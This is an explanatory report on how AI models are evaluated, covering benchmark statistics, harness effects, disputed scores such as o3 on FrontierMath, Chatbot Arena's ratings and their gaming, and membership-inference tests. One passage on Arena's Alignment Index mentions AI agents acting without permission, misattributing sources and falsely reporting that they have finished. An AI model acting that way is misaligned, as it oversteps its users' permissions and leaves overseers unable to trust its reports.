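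Comparing two models is harder because both scores are uncertain. If each model answers its own random sample of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. The scores must then differ by about 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a gap of 2 points in this way would take roughly 3,100 questions per model.

Giving both models the same questions usually helps. Some questions are hard for every model, and when both models fail the same ones, those failures cancel out of the comparison. Only the questions on which the models disagree count. If model A alone is right on *b* questions and model B alone is right on *c*, the standard error of the difference is:

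√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 questions right and model B gets 385, a difference of 3 points. If they had answered separate samples of questions, a difference this size could easily be due to chance. But if both took the same test and disagreed on only 45 questions, with A right on 30 and B on 15, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. If they disagreed on 125 questions, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the result would again be inconclusive. This calculation requires both models' results on each question, not just their overall percentages.

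All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same passage give less information than ten unrelated ones, so the true error is larger than the calculated one. The formulas also account only for chance in which questions the tester drew, not for any effect of the prompt or the harness.

### When the harness changes the score

The 15-point gap between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores, mentioned earlier, is the best-known example of a harness effect. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error is about 0.4 points and chance can't explain the gap. In 2023, users noticed that the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of downloadable models, gave LLaMA far lower scores than Meta had published. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences between three programs used to run the exam.

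The original program, written by the benchmark's creators, chose whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. HELM had the model produce its most likely next token and marked it wrong unless that was the correct letter. A model whose most likely next token was "Zygote" could still score under the first method but not under the second. The version of lm-evaluation-harness then in use compared the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". The prompts also differed slightly.

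| Model | Original program | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The choice of program also changed which model scored higher. LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by more than 6 points in HELM but lost to it by about 4 in the harness. Volunteers soon changed the harness to match the original program, so this particular discrepancy no longer exists. Testing a closed model that returns only text requires something like HELM's method, because the other two methods need probabilities.

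Similarly, scores on agent tests depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Batzner and colleagues collected results from CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the findings of published papers from their code. With the Claude Code scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 per cent and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 42.2 and Opus 4.1 scored 51.1. The test has only 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's change of four tasks could be luck, but Opus 4.5's change of sixteen almost certainly isn't.

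### Running a test again

Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen HELM tests on three small open-weight models to check published results, comparing the scores question by question. The scores agreed closely in most of the 42 comparisons, and the researchers traced the main exceptions to particular causes.

All three comparisons on a product-matching test failed because the old and new runs had no questions in common. Both runs used the same data and random seed, but a newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, put the rows in a different order and so changed which 1,000 examples the program drew. The question numbers still matched, so anyone who lined up the results by number would have compared answers to different questions. On a reasoning test, the Pythia model's official score was zero because all its replies began with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer,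 so the saved replies were empty. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model on their own machine, it gave real answers and got some right. On a test of factual knowledge, about 8 per cent of the scores differed, which is plausible for a test that samples answers at random.

They could work all this out because HELM had published its logs and the models were available to download. The reasoning-test problem probably arose because the official run used an outside hosting service. Yet about 98 per cent of the results in the *Every Eval Ever* database don't record which service ran the model.

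A single rerun is often cheap. Batzner and colleagues estimate that a test of 1,000 questions, with about 100 tokens per question and 20 per answer, costs about 2 cents on a very cheap model and $1.60 on an expensive one with a second model as judge. Repeating all of the roughly 230,000 evaluations in the database would cost between $4,100 and $368,000, and they think the upper part of that range is more realistic. Testing agents is far more expensive. One run of Opus 4.1 on the 45 CORE-Bench tasks cost $412. A hobbyist can therefore afford to check a company's score on a multiple-choice exam, but may not be able to afford to check its claims about agents, which often matter more to customers.

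### What published results leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited how people report test results, using the *Every Eval Ever* database and other public records. The audit covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Both the audit and the database are projects of the EvalEval Coalition.

Reuel and colleagues first measure whether a result comes with the basic settings needed to run the test again. They flag each combination of a model, a benchmark (or part of one) and a metric, such as accuracy, if its record lacks the temperature or the maximum reply length. For agent tests, they also require the harness, the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run. They flagged 96.5 per cent of 50,461 combinations. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders had filled in 16.6 per cent of the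 basic fields on average, and developers had filled in none.

This measure can pass a result that lacks its prompt, yet it requires a temperature even for tests that only compare log-probabilities and don't need one. The audit also depends on what reached the database, so a setting reported only in a paper's appendix may count as missing. The figure is good evidence that someone working from the shared record would have to guess the settings, but weaker evidence that the testers never disclosed them.

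A second measure covers documentation of the benchmarks themselves, such as each one's purpose and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of 28 fields filled in. The system that supplies many of these fields had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, which helps explain the low median.

Reuel and colleagues also checked who reported each result. For 98.2 per cent of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, they found only one reporting party, so readers can seldom compare two independent attempts at the same measurement. That party was often an outsider, such as a leaderboard operator, rather than the model's developer. Results that only the developer had reported were more common on agent benchmarks (15.1 per cent) than on safety ones (0.8 per cent).

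The last measure is disagreement. Two scores diverge if they are more than 5 per cent of the scale apart, or 5 points on a test marked out of 100. Of the 181 metric groups in which several organisations had reported a score, 94 (51.9 per cent) diverged, compared with only 7.2 per cent of all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter. The threshold also ignores sampling error, so some of the gaps on short tests may be chance. The audit therefore can't show that half of all published scores are unreliable, but it gives readers a good reason to look for a second result before relying on the first.

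### Reflection 70B

Outsiders did get a second result in two well-known cases. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B tuned to detect and correct its own mistakes. He called it the world's best open-source model and published benchmark scores to support the claim, including 89.9 per cent on MMLU.

The testing company Artificial Analysis ran the downloadable weights and got an MMLU score no better than that of Meta's previous model, Llama 3 70B. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and gave some testers access to a private API. Artificial Analysis got better results there but could not tell whether the API was running the model that people could download. Users on r/LocalLLaMA and elsewhere then sent prompts to a public version of the API and found signs that it was passing their requests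 to Anthropic's Claude.

Shumer apologised within days. In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and hosted the API, denied that the API had ever used Claude. He published the weights, data and test code, and said that a bug in the code had inflated two of the mathematics scores. His rerun of the MATH benchmark gave about 71 per cent, compared with almost 80 in the announcement.

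Outsiders found the problem within days because they could download the weights and test them. Tests through the API were less clear because nobody outside the company could see which model was answering. Anyone who tests a closed model has to trust the company about which model they are testing.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed a reasoning model called o3. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that every other model scored below 2 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and that o3 could get over 25 per cent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", or with a great deal of computing for each problem. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the research institute Epoch AI, which had created the benchmark, ran its own test. Epoch's figure was about 10 per cent, and *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that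 the released model did markedly worse than OpenAI had claimed.

According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the December figure was probably an upper bound from a version that used more computing. OpenAI had also published a lower score in line with Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems, with 180 in the earlier set and 290 in its own. With samples of those sizes, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, so something else must account for most of the 15-point gap.

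Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. Candid.Technology quotes Zhou as saying the changes made it "more cost efficient" and "more useful in general". *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10* (Gülen, 2025) reports that ARC Prize, which runs a different benchmark and had tested the December version, also said the released versions used less computing. This makes OpenAI's explanation credible. The December score may well have been accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but customers couldn't buy that system.

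By then OpenAI's part in creating the benchmark had already caused an argument. In January, Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and their solutions. The exception was a set of 50, still in preparation, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement.

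OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal, according to The Decoder. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke it, and a model that had memorised the solutions would probably have scored well above 10 per cent in Epoch's test. But outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept the agreement. The lower score became public because Epoch was free to test any model and publish the result.

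### Reporting practice in 2026

Companies still choose which results appear in their launch announcements, including the scores they give for rivals. Fortune (2026) followed changes to OpenAI's announcement of its Astra model on 3 September. Within three hours, the score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one test fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent, and by the next day it was 83. The score for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83 to 80.5 and back to 83. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of reasoning puzzles, was 98.6 per cent in a draft sent to journalists and 99.99 in the published version.

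OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the puzzles, had also measured 99.9 per cent with an especially powerful set-up, so that claim had outside support. The changes to Fable 5.1's score are harder to interpret. The model presumably stayed the same that afternoon, so the score must have depended on how the test was run or which source OpenAI used. Readers who saw only one version of the table wouldn't have known that a rival's score could change by almost 10 points.

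To make independent test results easier to find, Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026. It lets people add results to a model's page on the Hub by proposing a change that anyone can see and discuss. The pages for some benchmarks gather these results into leaderboards. The system is less useful for the many closed models that have no page on the Hub.

### Public and sealed tests

Anyone can check a public benchmark's questions, rerun it and argue about the answers. But the questions may end up in training data, which is known as contamination, and developers can tune their models to them. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new questions to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models from the Phi and Mistral families scored up to 13 points lower on the new questions. Finding contamination in a particular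 closed model is a separate problem with its own statistical methods.

Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, but fewer people can then find mistakes in them. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a FrontierMath update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, about eighteen months after the benchmark appeared. Only 12 of the current 338 problems are public. More openness might have exposed some of the errors sooner, though few people can check problems that take specialists hours or days. Errors in a benchmark can also hide differences between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B gave the same number of wrong answers on GSM8K, but on a corrected version Llama gave eight times as many as Claude.

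Cruz and Aji propose a compromise modelled on school olympiads. Organisers would collect new problems in secret and publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted set, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Developers would submit their models before seeing even the types of task, and the organisers would run every model in one harness. Afterwards they would publish the problems, code and results for critics to inspect. This would prevent developers from testing many versions on the problems and reporting only the best.

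Nobody has yet run such an event, and its few tasks might favour some models by luck. The organisers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, but they have to send the sealed questions to a closed model's owner, whose servers could keep a copy. A sealed set therefore works best on a closed model the first time, and after that testers need new questions or a company they trust. The company could also change the system during the test or route hard questions elsewhere. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few questions to catch unstable behaviour, and they would report results for closed models separately, with lower assurance.

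### Releasing the result of every question

In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluators should routinely publish each question, the model's answer and its score. To show that this is practical, they built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

For each question, analysts calculate the average score across models, which measures how easy it is, and the correlation between models' results on it and their scores on the rest of the test. On a good question this correlation is clearly positive, because stronger models get it right more often. If it is near zero or negative, the question may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Jiang and colleagues found fewer such questions in MMLU-Pro than in the original MMLU, which supports its makers'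 claim to have improved the test. They also found that many MMLU-Pro questions had become too easy to separate current models.

Jiang and colleagues' most striking example is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles about animals. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The puzzles should all test the same simple kind of deduction, but when the researchers grouped them by which models got them right, the three resulting groups matched the answers. One contained only puzzles whose answer was "sheep", another almost only "wolf", and the third mostly "mouse" and "cat". Some models apparently did well partly because they tended to name certain animals, which the overall percentages did not show.

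One objection is that publishing every question will contaminate future models. Jiang and colleagues reply that developers can filter known questions out of their training data, and that evaluators can hold some questions back or delay their release. The second reply is more convincing, because outsiders can't verify that the developer of a closed model has filtered its data in good faith. Testers can also keep the questions private and publish a fingerprint of each one, along with whether each model got it right. Readers could then calculate the smaller margin of error that applies when two models answer the same questions.

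The other objection is that sharing the answers takes extra work. Evaluators don't need to pay for the answers again after running a test, but they do have to convert, check and upload the files. Jiang and colleagues admit that somebody must also maintain the shared archive for years. For a volunteer who has just tested a model on 500 questions, the extra effort is small, and sharing the answers lets other people find mistakes that she missed.

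## Public voting on paired answers

Many chatbot requests, such as writing a wedding speech, have no single correct answer, so benchmarks cover them poorly. In May 2023 LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities, launched Chatbot Arena, a website where the public judges the answers instead. Anyone can type a request and get answers from two anonymous models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and then sees the models' names. The site soon became the best-known ranking of language models. Its operators later renamed it LMArena, and then Arena.

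### From votes to ratings

A simple share of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each model a strength β and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The Arena then multiplies each strength by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds a constant. With ratings *R* on this scale, the formula becomes:

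P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A model rated 1,300 should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64 per cent, of its battles against a model rated 1,200. With a gap of 17 points, the stronger model should win only about 52 per cent. Models several places apart in the ranking may therefore be almost equally popular if their ratings are close.

The numbers look like chess players' Elo ratings, and the Arena used Elo at first. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that Elo gives recent games more weight, while Bradley-Terry counts old and new battles equally because it assumes that a model's strength stays the same. Bradley-Terry also doesn't need every pair of models to meet. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, it predicts that A would beat C. This works only if battles connect all the models, directly or through others, and the kinds of request stay similar.

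After *n* battles against equal opponents, a model's rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points. After 3,000 battles the standard error is 6.3 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 points either way. To show this uncertainty, Arena now gives each model a range of possible ranks as well as a single rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own.

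### What a vote measures

Each vote records which of two answers one person preferred for one request. Votes are good evidence about tone, clarity and whether an answer suits the person who asked, which exam questions hardly measure. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, because someone asking about an unfamiliar medicine may not notice a mistake that is stated confidently. The Decoder reported a critic's complaint that small models with "little to no real-world knowledge" appeared near the top of the ranking, while Claude 3.5, which he found among the best for everyday use, ranked much lower.

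Ratings also depend on what visitors choose to ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough outside audit of the site, cites a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer. At the time, the Arena also limited requests to 12,000 characters, which kept out most long documents. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical queries, though "persuasive" is too strong, since a programmer may vote for code because it ran. Still, a vote on a short exchange is weak evidence of how a model would handle a week of work.

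The Arena has tried to correct some of this. In November 2025 it added a ranking based on the 5.5 per cent of requests that needed the most expertise, and others for fields such as law and medicine. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage. The Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula so that neither should raise a model's rating, but this method can't correct biases that nobody has measured.

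### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, advertised "an experimental chat version" with an Arena rating of 1,417, enough for second place. That version was different from the one people could download.

After users raised questions, the Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Arena then tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

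In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta had not said that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, left the company, he told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

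The Arena promised to tighten its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants a public rating for a model it is previewing on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the company releases a different one, the Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can retest it.

### Who audited the Arena, and how

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the end of the same month. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models, or at its research arm. The others were at Princeton, Stanford, Waterloo, MIT, Ai2 and the University of Washington. The authors disclose that the Arena ranked several Cohere models. They say they began the study after noticing that their Aya Expanse model seemed to appear in few battles. Cohere stood to gain from some of the changes they recommend, so their counts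 from public records deserve more trust than results that depend on their own assumptions.

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard statistics on 243 models from 42 providers. The public records left out models that companies were testing privately under code names. To find these, they ran a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. The script asked each anonymous model who had trained it, then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie to avoid disturbing the ratings.

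The script found 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from university labs. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. The counts are approximate because models can misidentify their makers, and some of the Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The Arena team's reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, does not dispute the counts.

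LMArena does dispute that the policy was secret or favoured anyone. It says its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI, which answers the charge that the Arena turned smaller companies away. But LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old one had not made this clear.

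### Publishing only the best score

Private testing lets a company try several variants and publish only the highest score. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants, so that their ratings differ only by luck. The highest rating falls below a given point only if all ten do. If each has probability *F* of falling below that point, all ten do with probability *F*¹⁰. This equals one half when *F* is about 0.933, so on a normal curve the median highest rating is 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The mean is almost the same, at 1.54 standard errors above.

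With 3,000 votes per variant, the published rating would therefore be about 10 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the minimum the Arena now requires, it would be about 17 points too high. Testing 27 variants with 3,000 votes each would raise the expected excess to about 13 points.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their Aya Vision 8B model to LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, and the gap is indeed well within what chance would produce. The criticism still holds, because a company could have published the luckier score and gained four places. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap probably includes some real difference in quality.

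The fiercest argument was over a simulation. Singh and colleagues reported that private testing could add about 100 points to a company's best score. Their revised paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary in it still gives 100 for ten. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena team objects that the result depends on how different the variants are assumed to be, and that it mixes luck with real differences between models. LMArena's own simulation of identical variants produced an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The simple calculation above would give about 14, so the two sides differ little on the effect of luck alone.

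Suppose ten variants really differ in quality, their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest measured rating should then be about 32 points above the group's true average. About 29 of those points come from choosing a variant that voters really prefer, and only 3 from luck. LMArena is therefore right that a large gain must come mostly from a more popular model, and that 100 points is not an estimate of statistical bias.

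That does not answer the complaint about fairness. A company that privately tests 27 variants can find out which one voters like best, while a rival without private tests has to guess. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, this advantage let a weaker family of models outrank a stronger one.

LMArena also says that any excess in a score due to luck quickly goes to zero as new votes arrive, but the speed depends on how many arrive. If the Arena pools old and new votes, an excess of 10 points from 3,000 private votes is still 5 points after another 3,000. Companies usually announce a model's rank at launch, when there are few new votes. Since September 2025 the Arena has marked such ratings "preliminary" until it has collected enough votes after the model's release.

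### Who gets the votes and the data

The Arena also decides how often each model appears. In the script's sample, one Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in 34 per cent of battles on their busiest days. The highest figure for any Ai2 model was 3.4 per cent. Each day's figure came from only 100 to 200 battles, so the busiest day overstates a model's usual rate, but chance can't explain a tenfold gap. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer that. Its researchers had earlier proposed choosing the pairs whose results were most uncertain, but Singh and colleagues found no sign that the site did so.

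A company whose models appear more often also gets more data, because every battle sends a user's request to both models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent. The 83 open-weight models received 29.7 per cent between them, and 41 fully open ones received 8.9 per cent. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8 per cent for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent. Most of this dispute is about what counts as open. LMArena includes open-weight models like Llama, and the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6 per cent.

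To see whether the data gives a company an advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. Arena conversations made up none of the training examples for the first copy, 30 per cent for the second and 70 per cent for the third. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

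| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 as a relative gain of 112 per cent. LMArena points out that a language model judged the answers and no humans voted, so the experiment can't show how far a model would climb on the Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the number, but the experiment still shows that a developer can improve a model's answers to Arena-style requests without improving its exam results. In Cohere's records, 7.3 per cent of requests from December 2024 also recurred word for word the next month.

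### Models that stop appearing

The Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by March and April 2025, mostly without notice to their makers. Together, the two kinds of withdrawal affected about 88 per cent of open-weight models and 89 per cent of fully open ones, slightly more than the 80 per cent of closed models affected. LMArena did not contest the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

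Withdrawing a model can distort the ratings of those that remain if people's requests change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model D beat model B only 10 per cent of the time on the first task but 80 per cent of the time on the second, so D should have risen in the rankings as users moved from the first task to the second. When they retired D halfway through, its early losses still counted but it could not gain new wins, and the final order of the four models changed. In a second simulation, the rankings were wrong because too few pairs of models had been compared directly.

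The authors chose the win rates themselves, so these simulations show that withdrawals can cause errors but not how large the errors were on the real site. But requests there did change, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. Withdrawal also prevents new votes on old models, which limits long-run comparisons.

### Fake votes

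Outsiders can distort the ratings too. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing a few votes can change which models lead on the Arena and on similar sites. It also cites Min and colleagues, who showed that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. A few hundred votes can matter because each model gets only a small part of the total. For example, a model that has won half of 3,000 battles against equal opponents would gain about 11 rating points from 100 extra wins.

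An attacker first has to recognise the model behind an anonymous answer, and Huang and colleagues found that attackers can do this accurately. The Arena discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. *Leaderboard Hacking* argues that even an impartially run leaderboard can be manipulated if it relies on Bradley-Terry.

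### Rules and ownership in late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, meets one of them in full.

| Recommendation in April 2025 | Policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Companies get private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
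| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Companies may test several, with no stated number |
| Retire closed and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Since July 2025 the Arena has also given more weight to battles involving models that appear less often. This offsets the effect of unequal sampling on the ratings but widens their margins of error. It doesn't change how much data each company receives. The Arena still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models.

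The academic project is now a company, Arena Intelligence. In September 2025 it began selling detailed analyses of models, based on its users' feedback, to AI developers and other businesses, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. That month, Arena said it had more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, up from about 3 million votes a year earlier.

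Investors put $150 million into Arena in January 2026, valuing it at $1.7 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a further round in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena said in its announcement that the world needs a neutral third party to check AI in real use. But it sells its service to the kind of companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. There is no public evidence that payment has changed a rating. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of its work, but they can't see the private tests.

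Arena has also begun ranking models by measures other than votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks by signs such as whether users download the resulting files, complain or try again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks how often agents act without permission, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished. These rankings cover some of the work that votes on single answers miss, but they depend heavily on how Arena defines each sign. On 12 October Arena changed its measure of how reliably agents use the command line, using a language model to decide which commands had failed, and many models' positions shifted as a result.

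## Statistical tests for what a closed model was trained on

Few companies publish a list of the texts used to train a closed model, so outsiders have to infer its training data from its behaviour. Copyright holders want to know whether a model was trained on their work, and some, including The New York Times, have sued OpenAI. Clinics may suspect that a company trained a model on their patients' conversations, and people who run benchmarks want to know whether the test questions were in its training data.

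A single document usually leaves only a faint trace in a model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. Developers train on enormous datasets and often go through them only once, so each text changes the weights very little. Texts outside the dataset also share many phrases with texts inside it. For example, a news story outside the dataset may repeat quotations from several stories in it.

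### Scoring one document

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a document was in the training data. The tester calculates a score for the document and concludes that it was included if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the document's tokens. Predictable texts score high even if they weren't in the training data, so researchers have tried several corrections. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens. The zlib ratio compares how predictable the text is to the model with how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it.

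The tester needs similar documents that were certainly not in the training data to set the threshold. The *false-positive rate* is the share of these that the test wrongly flags. Researchers often summarise a test by its *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

### Tests that detect the date instead

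A poor comparison group can make a useless test look good. Many researchers tried their tests on WikiMIA, which compares old Wikipedia articles that were in the training data with articles written after training ended. The two groups also differ in age, so a test that only detects an article's age can appear to detect whether the model saw it.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that Min-K% was detecting the age of WikiMIA's articles rather than whether a model had trained on them. On WikiMIA, Min-K% had an AUC of nearly 0.7 for EleutherAI's Pythia models. The researchers then compared seen and unseen Wikipedia articles from the same period, using a portion of Pythia's training dataset, the Pile, that EleutherAI had held out of training. The AUC fell to about 0.5. When they compared the held-out articles with WikiMIA's newer ones, the AUC was 0.7 again, even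 though Pythia had trained on neither group.

Other collections share WikiMIA's problem. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, examined six such collections with a program that only counted words, without using a language model. In all six, it found strong differences between the supposed training documents and the unseen ones. *FiMMIA* (late 2025) still found severe mismatches in most of the recent text and image collections it checked.

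*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) built a fairer test from Ai2's OLMo 2, whose training data is public. It matched seen and unseen documents on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, and removed unseen documents that shared too many 13-token sequences with the training data. A word-counting program could then do no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

The best of 18 membership tests had an average AUC of only 0.68. The zlib ratio, one of the oldest and simplest, tied for first. The tests did much better on purpose-built mathematics problems than on web pages, scientific papers or code. When Shi and colleagues swapped in training documents that did not match the unseen ones, some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. A tester with a mismatched comparison group therefore can't assume the result is too high and correct it by adjusting it downwards.

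In a real dispute the problem is worse, because nobody outside the company knows the right answer. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can tell how well any such test works without a proper sample of the scores it would give if the company had not used the document. A better scoring method doesn't solve this. A novelist's unpublished drafts may be the nearest thing to such a sample, but drafts differ from an edited book in ways that may well affect the scores.

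### Pooling many documents

An author or publisher usually has many texts, and a test that is nearly useless on one text can still work on the whole collection. *Dataset inference* pools the weak signals from each text to judge whether a developer trained a model on the collection.

Suppose that training documents score on average 0.1 standard deviations higher than unseen ones, and that both sets of scores follow a normal curve. For a single document:

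AUC = Φ(0.1/√2) ≈ 0.53

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of unseen documents would catch only about 6 per cent of training documents. But if the tester compares the average score of 1,000 suspect documents with that of 1,000 unseen controls, the expected z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) is:

z = 0.1 / √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 2.2

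If the company had used the documents, z-scores would vary around 2.2, and about 72 per cent would pass the usual one-sided 5 per cent threshold. Without that use, chance would produce a score at least that high only about 1.3 per cent of the time. With only 100 documents in each group, the expected z-score would be 0.7, which is too low to count as evidence.

The formula gives the same result whether or not training caused the difference. If the suspect documents score 0.1 standard deviations higher because they are older or better edited, the z-score is also 2.2. With 10,000 documents in each group, it is 7. Adding documents reduces the role of chance, but it also makes a difference caused by a bad comparison group look more convincing.

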